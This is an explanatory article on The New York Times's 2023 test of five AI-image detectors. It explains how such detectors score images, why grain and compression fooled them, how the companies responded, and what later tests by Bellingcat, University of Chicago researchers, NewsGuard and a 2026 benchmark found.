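# The New York Times's 2023 test of AI-image detectors

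## The detectors and how the Times tested them

AI image generators such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion make pictures from written descriptions. An AI-image detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a picture came from one of these generators. By mid-2023, several companies and at least one independent developer had put detectors online. On 28 June 2023, The New York Times published "How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?", in which reporters Stuart A. Thompson and Tiffany Hsu tested five detectors on more than a hundred real and AI-generated images. The detectors were often right, but small changes to an image could reverse their results.

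The test followed several months in which fake pictures had fooled many people. The best known showed Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Pablo Xavier, a 31-year-old construction worker, made it by typing a description into Midjourney (Yona TR Golding, *Do AI Detection Tools Work?*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). That picture did no obvious harm, but in May 2023 the stock market dipped briefly after two Twitter accounts that post breaking and financial news shared a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. One account had over a million followers and the other over half a million. Both deleted their posts after the local fire department denied the story. Gizmodo submitted the Pentagon picture to one of the new detectors, Optic's AI or Not, which classified it as human-made.

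AI-image detectors mostly do not measure the flaws people notice in generated pictures, such as the badly drawn hands, lettering and backgrounds common in early 2023. It is natural to think they do, and Pieuvre, a French-language Canadian news site, explained their appeal that way, reasoning that if generated pictures have telltale flaws, another AI should be able to find them.

### From pixels to a verdict

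To build a detector, developers start with two large collections of images, one real and one generated, and attach the correct label to every image. They feed the images to a neural network, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each, and they adjust the network's internal settings to bring those numbers closer to the labels. Researchers commonly measure the error with a formula called binary cross-entropy. If y is the label (1 for a generated image, 0 for a real one) and p is the number that the network returns, the penalty is

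−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The penalty for a generated image is about 0.11 if p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if p = 0.1. Training reduces the total penalty over the collection, and p becomes an estimate of the probability that an image is AI-generated.

In the last step, the detector turns the estimate into a verdict. *Handcrafted Feature Fusion for Reliable Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes this step in the usual formal way. The detector is a function f that gives an image x a score p = f(x), and the verdict is "AI-generated" if p is at least a threshold τ and "real" if it is lower.

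In the standard version of this method, nobody tells the network which features of an image to use. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, reviewed the statistical traces that researchers have since identified, most of which are invisible to a casual viewer. Many generators make a picture partly by enlarging a small internal version of it, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that photographs lack. Another trace is in the grain, the fine random variation in pixel values that researchers call noise. Grain tends to be fairly even across a photograph, whereas in generated images its strength tends to rise and fall with the complexity of the texture beneath it.

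Compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail, easily damages these fine traces because it alters the pixel values that contain them. Resizing, blurring and added grain do the same. Xu and colleagues report that all four generally reduce accuracy, and that heavier treatment reduces it more. Adding compressed and resized copies to the training images helps, but some detectors that rely on grain remain fragile under compression.

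A detector can also learn to rely on any difference between the real and generated training images, even one unrelated to AI. Researchers who examined DIRE, an academic detector with a reputation for robustness, found that it relied heavily on signs of JPEG compression, because its real training images had been compressed that way and its generated ones had not. Similarly, if all the real images show cars and all the generated ones show faces, the detector will learn to tell cars from faces. Researchers therefore try to match the content of the two collections, for instance by captioning each real photograph and having a generator make a picture from the caption.

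This matching helps to explain why a detector of this kind ignores whether a scene is plausible. A person who sees the Pope in a fashionable coat may ask whether he would wear it, but the network has not been trained on that question. Its training labels record how each image was made, and if the developers have matched the collections well, the subject of a picture gives no clue to its label. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, call such classifiers "semantically-agnostic" and contrast them with professional artists, who check for faults of technique, logic and composition. *Learning to Falsify* (2026) cites work in which suppressing information about a picture's meaning made a detector better at handling unfamiliar images.

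Some newer detectors do assess meaning, using large models that can describe a picture and reason about its contents. In *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) judge these models inadequate on their own because they miss the subtle traces, and propose combining them with pixel-based detectors. How much of this applies to all five services of 2023 must partly be inferred, because the companies kept most of their methods secret. The public information suggests that the services analysed pixels. *Testing AI or Not*, an article by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, which set out to repeat the Times experiment with one of the services, describes all five tools as analysing the data in an image, sometimes millions of pixels, for clues and patterns.

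### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a real image that it labels as AI-generated, and a false negative is an AI-generated image that it labels as real. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated images that it labels as AI-generated. Suppose, to take an invented case, that someone gives a detector 60 generated images and 40 real ones, with these results:

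| | Verdict: AI-generated | Verdict: real |
|---|---|---|
| 60 generated images | 48 | 12 (false negatives) |
| 40 real images | 6 (false positives) | 34 |

The detection rate is 48 out of 60, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Overall the detector is right 82 times in 100, but that figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

The share of fakes among the images affects how far a user can trust a detector's verdict. If a picture desk ran 1,000 photographs through this detector and 20 were fakes, the detector would catch 16 of the fakes and wrongly flag 147 of the 980 real photographs, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. This problem is hard to see in a test with roughly equal numbers of real and generated images.

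Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the developer of the invented detector raised τ from 0.5 to 0.8, false positives might drop from six to one and the detection rate from 80% to 65%. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) warns that 0.5, the standard choice, can be a poor one when scores do not centre on that value or when one kind of error does more harm than the other. A service that authenticates artworks, for example, may need a very low false-positive rate to avoid wrongly accusing human artists of cheating.

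Testers face the same choice when a service returns a percentage. Ha and colleagues, who later tested three of the five services on art, thought a single cut-off at 50% too fragile. They counted scores below 40% as "human" and scores above 60% as "AI-generated", and left out the images in between. This excluded only 0.54% of Hive's results and 4.29% of Optic's. With a detector that gives more scores in the middle range, the same rule could remove many of the hard cases and make the tool appear better than it is.

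### The five services

Hive, which sells content-moderation software to online platforms, announced its detector in September 2022 (Hive, 2022). It pitched the detector to art and stock-photo sites that needed to enforce new bans on AI-generated pictures. The company had trained it on millions of generated and human-made images, including photographs, paintings and memes. The detector returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a guess at which generator made the picture, and customers set their own threshold. In Hive's own example, a realistic Midjourney picture scored 0.968. Business customers connected their systems to the detector, and anyone could try a free demonstration on the web. The model card for a version that NVIDIA distributes, NVIDIA's *hive / ai-generated-image-detection*, describes it as a convolutional network, a common type of neural network that builds up its analysis from small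 patches of an image.

Sensity, an Amsterdam-based company, specialised in detecting deepfakes, or realistic fake footage of people. Its co-founder, Giorgio Patrini, described the business in I amsterdam's interview *Sensity deepfake detection*. According to Gizmodo, the company claimed in 2023 that it could detect pictures from DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, as well as face swaps, which fraudsters use to get past face scans. Pieuvre lists Sensity as a paid service but gives no price.

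AI or Not came from Optic, an American company founded by Andrey Doronichev, a former product director at Google. According to Decential's *AI or Not*, Optic first built the technology to authenticate images for marketplaces that traded NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Individuals could check a limited number of images for free. PetaPixel's *‘AI or Not’ is a Free Web App* (2023) quotes Optic as saying that the service compares a picture with "known patterns, artifacts, and characteristics" of AI models and of human-made images. PetaPixel, a photography news site, tried it on a handful of pictures less than two weeks before the Times published. AI or Not correctly identified a real photograph from a Nikon campaign and an AI-generated picture of a surfer that had won a photography competition. It missed a fake of Donald Trump kissing Anthony Fauci and returned "I don't know"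 for a fake of the actor Tom Hardy as James Bond.

Illuminarty offered basic detection for free and charged a monthly subscription for extras, such as a guess at the generator and a map of which parts of an image appeared to be AI-generated. *big spring update*, the unsigned post that launched the paid plans, reported 97.5% accuracy on images from Illuminarty's own collection but warned that users might get much lower accuracy. Illuminarty failed on some art styles and on many high-resolution images because it mistook the marks of automated digital brushes for traces of AI. It also failed on photographs, anime and game screenshots, which often carry similar traces from AI-based sharpening or enlarging. The failures on photographs are a serious problem for a newspaper interested in fake news photographs. The Times probably tested a version close to the one in the post, because Illuminarty's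 creator told Ha and colleagues in November 2023 that the model had not been updated for six months.

One person, using the name Umm-maybe, developed the fifth detector and published it for free on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *AI-image-detector*, under a licence that lets anyone download and reuse the model. The developer trained it on pictures from Reddit, labelling them "human" or "artificial" according to the forum they came from. The tool was designed to detect AI art, so checking news photographs was not its original purpose.

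Because of these differences in training, a ranking of the five detectors reflects the choice of test images as well as the quality of the software. Xu and colleagues describe how a standard classifier can be almost perfect on pictures from a generator included in its training and then fail on pictures from another family of generators. Hive had millions of images and a commercial reason to keep adding new generators, while Umm-maybe had only the images available on Reddit.

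### The design of the test

Thompson and Hsu ran more than a hundred real and AI-generated images through all five services and compared the verdicts with each image's known origin. They also submitted altered copies of some images to see whether the kinds of changes pictures undergo online would affect the verdicts. The article included examples such as a fake of Elon Musk kissing a robot, a fake historical photograph of a giant yeti and an AI-generated imitation of a Jackson Pollock painting.

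This was a sensible design for testing whether the tools could fail on pictures that ordinary readers might come across. It is less useful for measuring how often they fail, because about a hundred images leave only small groups once they are divided into real and generated, and into photographs and paintings. The published examples also may not be typical of the set, since striking cases make better journalism than routine ones.

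Independent accounts of the test leave out much of the detail. Bellingcat gives the number of tools and one result. Pieuvre adds the approximate number of images and a few more cases. A short blog post with the same title as the article, *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?*, quotes the newspaper's summary, including the phrases "five new services" and "more than 100 synthetic images and real photos". None of the three gives the number of real images, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate or a detection rate from them. They also omit which generators made the fakes, how the reporters chose the images, and what score counted as a verdict of "AI-generated".

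Illuminarty could not process images larger than three megabytes, and Ha and colleagues had to halve the width and height of some pictures before submitting them. Thompson and Hsu would have faced the same limit with any large file. Resizing can change a detector's score, but none of the three accounts gives the size or format of the images that the reporters submitted.

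## What the test found and how companies and experts responded

Independent accounts describe only about a dozen of the test's pictures individually. Gigazine, a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account, with the services' verdicts on each of them. Other outlets confirm a few of those verdicts and contradict one. The fakes came from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and similar generators, according to *The Battle Between AI-generated Images and Detection Tools*, a blog post by Newo, a company that sells AI agents.

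### The published cases

Two of the five services classified a fake picture of Elon Musk kissing a robot as real, and Bellingcat gives the same count. A creator using the name Guerrero Art had made it in Midjourney. That May, people were already sharing similar pictures by someone else as evidence that Musk would soon sell "robot wives". Tuquero (2023) investigated those pictures for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *These photos of Elon Musk kissing a 'robot wife' aren't real*. Pablo Xavier, who had also made the picture of the Pope, was the first to post them and had tagged them as AI art. He sent Tuquero screenshots of the prompts. Such evidence is much better than a detector's score, but someone trying to deceive people would not supply it.

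Only Hive flagged the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon. Gizmodo's earlier trial also found that AI or Not missed it, although Optic claimed at the time to identify 96% of AI-generated images. Sarah Thompson (2023), in *Fact Check*, tested Hive for the fact-checking site Lead Stories on 22 May, the day the picture spread. She submitted two virtually identical copies from Twitter, and Hive gave one a 25.7% likelihood of being AI-generated and the other 89.5%. With a threshold of 50%, Hive would have classified the first as real and the second as fake. Because the result can depend on which copy is submitted, the Times might have found that all five services missed the picture if it had used a different file.

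Sarah Thompson thought the higher score confirmed that the image was fake and the lower one was a false negative. The scores alone can't support that reading, because a real photograph could produce the same pair if one score were a false positive. The local fire department's denial was stronger evidence, as was the fact that the building in the picture isn't the Pentagon.

All five services missed a fake historical photograph of a giant, which Pieuvre describes as a yeti. Few readers would have believed it, but the result matters because a forger could use the same method. According to DailyAI, a technology news site, asking Midjourney for a poor-quality vintage photo was enough to fool some of the tools. If so, a forger needs only a few words in the prompt and doesn't have to edit the file afterwards.

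The test also included a portrait of Joe Biden extended with generative fill, a Photoshop feature that adds AI-generated content to an existing picture. Only Sensity flagged it. A single verdict suits such a picture badly because only part of it is a photograph. PetaPixel had run into the same problem with AI or Not, which missed a street photograph in which AI had changed a person's identity. PetaPixel thought this was understandable because Optic promised only to detect images made entirely by AI. By that standard, AI or Not did not malfunction on the Biden portrait either, but a user who did not know about this limit could easily take the verdict to mean that no part of the picture was AI-generated.

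A detector that flagged every trace of AI would also flag harmless edits. In *Bye-bye fake news*, Đuđić describes giving AI or Not an old family photograph that she had improved with AI enhancement software. The tool still classified it as human-made, which is the result most people would want. Whether an edit matters depends on what it changes in the scene, and a single score for the whole image does not show that.

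Thompson and Hsu also paired a real Jackson Pollock painting with an AI imitation. Pieuvre reports that four of the five services classified the imitation as authentic, but Gigazine reports the opposite. One of the outlets may have confused the paintings or the labels. Until someone resolves the conflict, the pair is poor evidence about how the detectors handled abstract art.

### Counting the verdicts

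Leaving aside the Biden portrait, Gigazine's account covers nine AI-generated pictures and three real ones in unaltered form. The verdicts add up as follows:

| Service | AI-generated pictures caught (of 9) | Real pictures misjudged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 8 | 0 |
| AI or Not | 6 | 2 |
| Sensity | 6 | 0 |
| Umm-maybe | 4 | 1 |
| Illuminarty | 2 | 0 |

Hive missed only the picture of the giant, which every other service also missed. Illuminarty classified all the real pictures correctly, but that is less impressive because it labeled ten of the twelve pictures real. A program that always answered "real" would also have gotten every real picture right. AI or Not, by contrast, flagged eight of the twelve as AI-generated.

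Together, the services were right in 26 of their 45 verdicts on AI-generated pictures, or 58%. The newspaper picked these examples for publication, so this figure should not be treated as a detection rate. The services probably did better on the full set. DailyAI reports that detectors such as Hive and Umm-maybe classified most of the AI-generated images correctly until the testers added grain.

Nine pictures are too few to estimate each service's true detection rate precisely, even if they had been a random sample. Hive detected eight of the nine, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates that fit the result) of about 52% to nearly 100%. Illuminarty detected two, which gives an interval of about 3% to 60%. The evidence that Hive is better is somewhat stronger than these overlapping ranges suggest, because both were tested on the same pictures and Hive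 caught six that Illuminarty missed.

The published cases prove that detectors can fail on several kinds of picture. To estimate how often they fail, a tester has to choose pictures without regard to how the detectors classify them and then report all the results. Bellingcat came closer to this in its follow-up. It used 100 real and 100 AI-generated images and made both sets available, but all the fakes came from Midjourney.

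Press accounts nevertheless described how often the tools failed, and their descriptions differed. The newspaper wrote in its own summary, which the blog post *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?* reproduces, that the services "at times fall short". Pieuvre wrote that the tools are not bad but are often wrong. Neither wording is clearly false, because "often" has no fixed meaning.

### The grain case

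In the test's most widely repeated result, a detector gave a black-and-white picture of a man a 99% likelihood of being AI-generated, but only 3.3% after the testers added a little grain. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image to 3.3% would not have fixed this, because the detector would then probably have flagged many real photographs too.

Optic's description of its own method suggests how grain could have this effect. The company gave the description to Đuđić, who published it on 29 June 2023, the day after the Times article, though not as a reply to the test. Optic treats an image as a clean picture plus noise, and says that cameras usually leave one type of noise and generators another. AI or Not uses spectral analysis, which measures how strong the noise is at each frequency, from broad variations to very fine ones. If the added grain is unrelated to the noise already in the picture,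 the power of the two simply adds at each frequency f:

P_total(f) = P_original(f) + P_grain(f).

In an invented example, a generator leaves noise with a power of 3 at some frequency, while a camera leaves noise with a power of 1, a ratio of 3. Adding grain with a power of 10 to both pictures raises the totals to 13 and 11, a ratio of about 1.2. The generator's trace is still in the file, but it is much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. The grain may also make the picture more like the film photographs among a detector's real training images. This is only a plausible explanation of the Times result, since neither DailyAI nor Business Insider names the detector that produced the two scores.

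The figures 99% and 3.3% are scores for a single picture before and after someone added noise to it. DailyAI makes clear that they come from one case, but Business Insider's *The most reliable AI image detectors can be tricked* (2023) says in its summary that "the likelihood of detection drops from 99% to 3.3%" when someone adds noise to "images". A reader would naturally take this to mean that detectors catch 99 in 100 ordinary fakes and about 3 in 100 grainy ones. Nothing in the coverage indicates that the Times measured a detection rate for grainy fakes.

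Business Insider also reports that Hive, one of the most successful services in the test, could no longer identify an AI-generated photo after editors made it "more pixelated". The difference between pixelation and grain matters when assessing Hive's explanation for its errors. Pixelating a picture merges neighbouring pixels into larger blocks, which removes detail, whereas grain adds random variation and leaves the resolution unchanged.

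### The companies' replies

According to Bellingcat, Kevin Guo, Hive's founder and chief executive, told the Times that resizing an image, distorting it or lowering its resolution alters the pixels and removes the "digital signal" a detector depends on. This explanation fits the two copies of the Pentagon picture well, because copies that look alike on Twitter can have been resized and compressed by different amounts, and one may have kept more of the signal than the other. It also fits Bellingcat's later finding that compression made the detector AI or Not less effective.

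Guo's explanation covers grain only if "distorting" includes adding something to the image. Grain does not shrink a picture or lower its resolution, and on the account above it hides the signal more than it removes it. So a service can't protect its users just by refusing small or heavily compressed files, since a large, high-resolution file with some added grain would still get through.

The image of the giant is harder to explain in this way. Midjourney generated the worn look as part of the picture and presumably enlarged the image by the same process that leaves traces in its other output, so the original file should have contained those traces. The reporters may have submitted a reduced copy. The detectors may also have learned to associate blur and film grain with real photographs, in which case a better copy would not have helped. Submitting the original file alongside a modern-looking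 Midjourney picture would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Guo's explanation also covers only false negatives. A fake that has lost its generator's signal should look real, but this doesn't explain why a detector would flag a real picture, as AI or Not did twice and Umm-maybe did once in Gigazine's examples. The explanation also doesn't address partial edits, where the signal may be intact but confined to one area.

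*The Battle Between AI-generated Images and Detection Tools*, a second-hand summary on a company's marketing blog, reports that Sensity and Inholo (the company behind Illuminarty) acknowledged limitations, as Hive did, and that Optic and Umm-maybe did not comment. It does not specify which limitations Sensity and Inholo accepted.

In umm-maybe's public model card, the developer warns that the tool is "not a deepfake photo detector". The developer dates the model to October 2022 and notes that its training images included nothing from Midjourney 5, which came out a few months before the Times test. The developer may have added these warnings after the test, because the same passage mentions DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released later. The card also lists a detection rate of 97.8% on the developer's own validation images, compared with four out of nine in Gigazine's examples. Part of that gap must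 come from the newspaper's choice of examples, but the detector was also given images from newer generators and photographs it was never meant to judge.

The same card suggests referring images that score 90% or more to a human expert. This is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it doesn't help catch fakes that score low, such as the grainy portrait, because the expert would never see them.

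Optic seems to have changed AI or Not after the summer of 2023. SlashGear's *We Tested This Popular AI Detection Tool And Here's What We Found* describes a later attempt to reproduce PetaPixel's trial. AI or Not no longer returned "I don't know" for the fake picture of Tom Hardy, even when the tester used the same image. It still labeled the fake of Donald Trump kissing Anthony Fauci as human-made, but added a notice about low resolution. The verdicts of June 2023 therefore describe the services as they were that month. Detectors still disagreed in 2026, when NewsGuard audited five tools, including Hive and AI or Not, and found that at least one differed from the rest on 35 of 45 images.

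### The experts' forecasts

According to Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist quoted by Business Insider, when someone builds a better generator, others build a better "discriminator", or detector, and developers then use that detector to build a still better generator. The last step is a real training method, in which a developer runs a generator's pictures through a detector and adjusts the generator until the detector's scores fall. This is especially convenient with a detector that anyone can download, such as Umm-maybe. Its developer evidently saw the risk, because the licence notice on the model card prohibits using the model in image generators to evade detection, though this will only stop people who respect licences.

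Chenhao Tan, a professor at the University of Chicago, was more pessimistic about where the contest would end. Tan thought that detectors might achieve some accuracy in the short term, but that in the long run AI would be able to recreate anything special that a human does with images, Pieuvre reports. A short calculation shows what this would mean for a detector. Let g(x) be the probability that a generator produces an image x, and r(x) the probability that x turns up among real images. If a detector sees equal numbers of both, the best score it can give is

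p(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + r(x)).

An image that is nine times as likely to come from the generator as to be real gets a score of 0.9. If the generator matched real images perfectly, g(x) and r(x) would be equal for every image, every score would be 0.5, and training could not make a detector more accurate than a coin toss.

The disagreement is therefore about whether generators will get that close, and whether anyone has a reason to make them do so. A company that sells an image generator mainly needs pictures that satisfy its customers, who can't see most of the traces that detectors use, so those traces could survive for a long time in pictures that look perfect. But forgers do have a reason to remove them. Pieuvre summed up the experts' view by saying that generators would always stay a few lengths ahead of detectors, a stronger claim than Rudin's description of two sides taking turns.

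The 2023 results don't settle the question, because neither the grain case nor the vintage giant required a better generator. They exposed weaknesses in the detectors of the time, which developers could try to fix by training on grainy and old-looking pictures. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told CJR in 2025 that detectors go out of date unless developers keep training them on new types of data. Lyu still thought the work worthwhile. His modest aim was to make it impossible to fool millions of people "with just a few clicks", which is about what it takes to add grain to a picture in ordinary editing software.

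## Later tests of the same weaknesses

### Controlled experiments

The Times published too few cases to give reliable error rates. In 2024, Ha and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who cite the Times article, came closer by testing Hive, Optic's AI or Not and Illuminarty on 280 works by 53 human artists and 350 AI-generated pictures. The works covered seven styles, from anime and watercolour to photography. The researchers used five image generators to make the AI pictures from captions of some of the human works, and cropped out artists' signatures, which many AI-generated pictures lack.

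They then altered the AI-generated pictures in several ways, including adding grain and compressing them heavily:

| Service | False positives (unaltered art) | Detection rate (unaltered) | Detection rate (with grain) | Detection rate (compressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 96.83% | 88.73% | 91.88% |
| AI or Not | 24.47% | 98.85% | 52.63% | 97.98% |
| Illuminarty | 67.40% | 95.31% | 61.43% | 93.19% |

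The researchers chose a strength of grain that would confuse the detectors as much as possible with the least visible change to the picture. Over hundreds of pictures, the effect was smaller than in the Times's best-known example and varied a lot between services. Hive lost about 8 percentage points and AI or Not lost 46. Ha and colleagues suspect that some training images already contained mild noise, which would have taught a detector to ignore it.

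The researchers describe the two lowest detection rates as close to random guessing, but whether they are also depends on the false-positive rate. A coin toss would flag half of the fakes and half of the real works. AI or Not flagged about half of the grainy fakes but only a quarter of the unaltered human art, so it did better than a coin, provided that grain doesn't also make human art look AI-generated. Nobody can check that condition, because the researchers report results with grain only for the AI-generated pictures. Illuminarty did worse than a coin on the same comparison, flagging a smaller share of the grainy fakes than of the unaltered human works.

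The Chicago rates also show how far to trust a service's alarms. If π is the share of fakes among the images, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged images that really are fake is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are fake. At its rates for unaltered pictures, AI or Not would flag about 99 of the fakes and 220 of the 900 real images, so only about 31% of the flagged images would be fake. If someone had added grain to all the fakes and the false-positive rate stayed the same, that share would drop to 19%. Hive had no false positives on the 280 works in this test, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, it would flag 97 fakes and nine real images, so about nine in ten flagged images would be fake.

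Illuminarty's results are hard to reconcile with the Times test. In Gigazine's account of the 2023 cases it leaned heavily towards "real", but in the Chicago test it caught nearly all the fakes and labelled two thirds of the human works as AI. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but its cause is unclear. An update could explain it. The creator said in November 2023 that the model had not changed for six months, but some of the Chicago pictures came from a version of Midjourney released the following month. The type of image could also explain it, since Illuminarty's developer had warned that the tool mistook the marks of digital brushes for AI, and most of the Chicago pictures were art. However, Ha and colleagues saw no notable effect of style on the detectors' results across seven styles, including photography.

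The same study also tested thirteen artists who had experience spotting AI-generated work. They were right 83% of the time on unaltered pictures, compared with 98% for Hive. But they missed only 9% of the fakes that the researchers had treated with Glaze, a program that artists use to protect their style from imitation, while Hive missed 21%. Pairing Hive with one expert raised accuracy on treated pictures from 87% to 93%, but lowered it on unaltered ones from 98% to 92%. A newsroom would therefore gain from such a pairing mainly when it suspects that someone has tampered with the file.

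None of these experiments included a news photograph in which AI had changed one detail. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found that most detectors classify these partly edited images by a processing trace across the whole picture, and largely fail to identify the part that AI made. Correctly flagging an edited photograph is therefore weak evidence that a detector has detected the edit itself.

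### Newsroom tests

Bellingcat repeated the Times experiment in September 2023 with AI or Not alone. The service identified all 100 Midjourney pictures when given the original files. It also classified 39 of 40 real paintings and every film still, animation still and video game screenshot as not AI-generated. It did worse on photographs from a competition, flagging six of 20 as AI-generated and giving no verdict on a seventh. All six had won prizes or honourable mentions from *Canadian Geographic*, and they were generally sharp, bright and detailed.

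The same service had a near-perfect score on Bellingcat's paintings but flagged a quarter of the human works in the Chicago test, possibly because old paintings are easier to classify. Half of Bellingcat's paintings came from the Renaissance, while the Chicago works came from living artists, some of whom worked in styles such as anime and fantasy that people often ask image generators to imitate.

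Bellingcat then reduced ten of the Midjourney pictures from between 1.2 and 2.2 megabytes to between 300 and 500 kilobytes, closer to what investigators usually have to work with. AI or Not now missed seven of the ten. It also judged ten compressed real pictures, and the results are more revealing when set side by side:

| Compressed pictures | Verdict: AI-generated | Verdict: real | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
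| 7 photorealistic fakes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 real photographs | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 AI-generated artworks | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 real paintings | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After compression, the service's verdict depended almost entirely on the type of picture. It called 13 of the 14 photographic images real and five of the six artworks AI-generated, whatever their origin. Bellingcat concluded that the service handled compressed real images well, but it also called every compressed fake photograph real, so its success with the real ones is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. The sample of 20 pictures is too small to establish this pattern, but it is worth testing further.

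It helps explain why AI or Not still caught 98% of the fakes in the Chicago study after much heavier compression. Ha and colleagues compressed only AI-generated pictures, and six of their seven styles were kinds of art. A detector that labeled all compressed art AI-generated would therefore have seemed unaffected by compression.

This can't be the whole explanation. Photography accounted for 50 of the 350 fakes, and a 98% detection rate means only about seven misses. AI or Not must have caught most of the compressed photographs, unless many of them had middling scores, which the researchers left out of their calculations. Optic may have improved the service between the two tests. The pictures may also have been altered differently. Bellingcat gives the new file sizes but doesn't say whether it reduced the pictures' dimensions, and resizing is one of the changes that Hive's chief executive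 had blamed for lost signals.

More recent research suggests that compression harms some detectors much more than others. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five research detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images detected and the share of real images accepted as real. Between the lightest and the heaviest compression, the detector GAPL fell from 91.3% to 74.7%, while the paper's own detector, CuRe, fell from 92.8% to 90.4%. *HEDGE* (2026) describes another detector that stayed above 97.9% on 2,000 images under strong compression, resizing or blurring. In both cases the developers were testing their own detectors, but the results make it hard to argue that compression must defeat every detector.

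The Times ran another test in February 2026, using more than a dozen detectors and chatbots on images, video and audio. *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*, Gavilan's article for the photography site DIY Photography, describes two of the cases. Nearly all the detectors failed to catch a generated picture of a seaside port, and some tools questioned or rejected a real photograph from the Israel-Hamas war. According to Gavilan, the tools were better at confirming real images than at catching fakes, and they still struggled with pictures that mixed the two. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi calls the overall accuracy inconsistent. Neither account gives the counts behind these statements, so it is unclear how far the results reflect a general tendency to label images as real.

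False positives can do serious harm in wartime. Gavilan cites a Guardian report that AI tools had dismissed authentic photographs of graves in Minab, Iran, as fake. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested for this kind of error in the spring of 2026. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war and made two altered versions of each with a chatbot. In one version the chatbot only improved the lighting and blurred the background. In the other it changed the meaning, for instance by adding smoke over a nuclear site. The table gives the number of images in each group of 15 that a tool labelled as AI-generated:

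| Tool | Authentic | Lightly retouched | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | unclear |

NewsGuard gives two conflicting figures for Hive on the last group. Its samples are also small, so a tool that made no errors on 15 authentic images could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 20%.

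AI or Not appears to have changed greatly since 2023, when it accepted edited photographs as real. In NewsGuard's test it flagged every misleading edit, but also 13 of the 15 harmless ones. Sightengine flagged few edits of either kind. A picture editor would want a tool that flags most misleading edits and passes most harmless ones, but none of the four tools with clear figures did both.

The companies' replies partly explain this. Dennis Ng, co-founder of ScamAI, told Blachez and colleagues that even a minor enhancement leaves a trace of AI editing, so his company's model will flag it. That fits the finding by Nebioglu and colleagues that detectors respond to how software has processed a picture. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, replied that the company designed its base model to flag only images that AI had generated entirely or edited heavily, and that it sells more advanced models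 for lighter edits. NewsGuard had used the free or cheapest version of each tool. But NewsGuard's misleading edits included new flags and a sinking ship, and a customer could reasonably expect a model for "heavily edited" images to catch more than a third of them.

Ng and Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the chief executive of AI or Not, attributed the false positives to poor image quality. Rawad Baroud, who runs ZeroGPT, blamed resizing and compression, and added that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can make a real picture resemble a generated one. In 2023 Hive had used lost image quality to explain why detectors miss fakes. Poor quality may cause both kinds of error, as compression did in Bellingcat's small test. If so, moving the threshold won't solve the problem. But poor quality can't explain why AI or Not had rejected the prize-winning photographs, which were large and sharp. Several of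 them had unusual lighting, so Baroud's remark about lighting fits them better.

Hive did not reply to NewsGuard's questions. It had no false positives among the 15 authentic images, but social media users had already cited a Hive score of 96.9% as proof that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that a video of him in a café was fake. Comparison with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. NewsGuard suspects that a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

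### Harder images

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 use pictures that their makers expected detectors to struggle with. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) retested two of the Times's original five detectors, Hive and Umm-maybe, along with 34 other systems. It has only 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. The fakes include face swaps, stills from generated videos and real photographs with small AI edits. Of the 100 images, 78 measure 256 pixels or less on the longer side, about the size of a thumbnail.

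Hive caught 24 of the 79 fakes (30.4%) and flagged none of the 21 real images. Umm-maybe caught 34 fakes (43.0%) but flagged four of the real images. These pictures are much smaller than those in the Chicago study and of different kinds, so the lower score doesn't show that Hive has become worse since it caught 97% of the Chicago fakes. Its tendency to err toward "real" has been more consistent. Hive wrongly flagged none of about 320 real pictures across Gigazine's cases, the Chicago study, NewsGuard's audit and this benchmark, although the Netanyahu video shows that it can make this mistake.

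Hive's scores were also more informative than its verdicts. Deshmukh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.900 for Hive, which means it would score a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real image about 90% of the time. Many fakes evidently scored higher than the real images but below the 50% threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but 21 real images are too few to estimate how many more false alarms it would have caused. Hive was right on 45 of the 100 images, but overall accuracy is a poor measure on this set because a program that called every image fake would have been right on 79.

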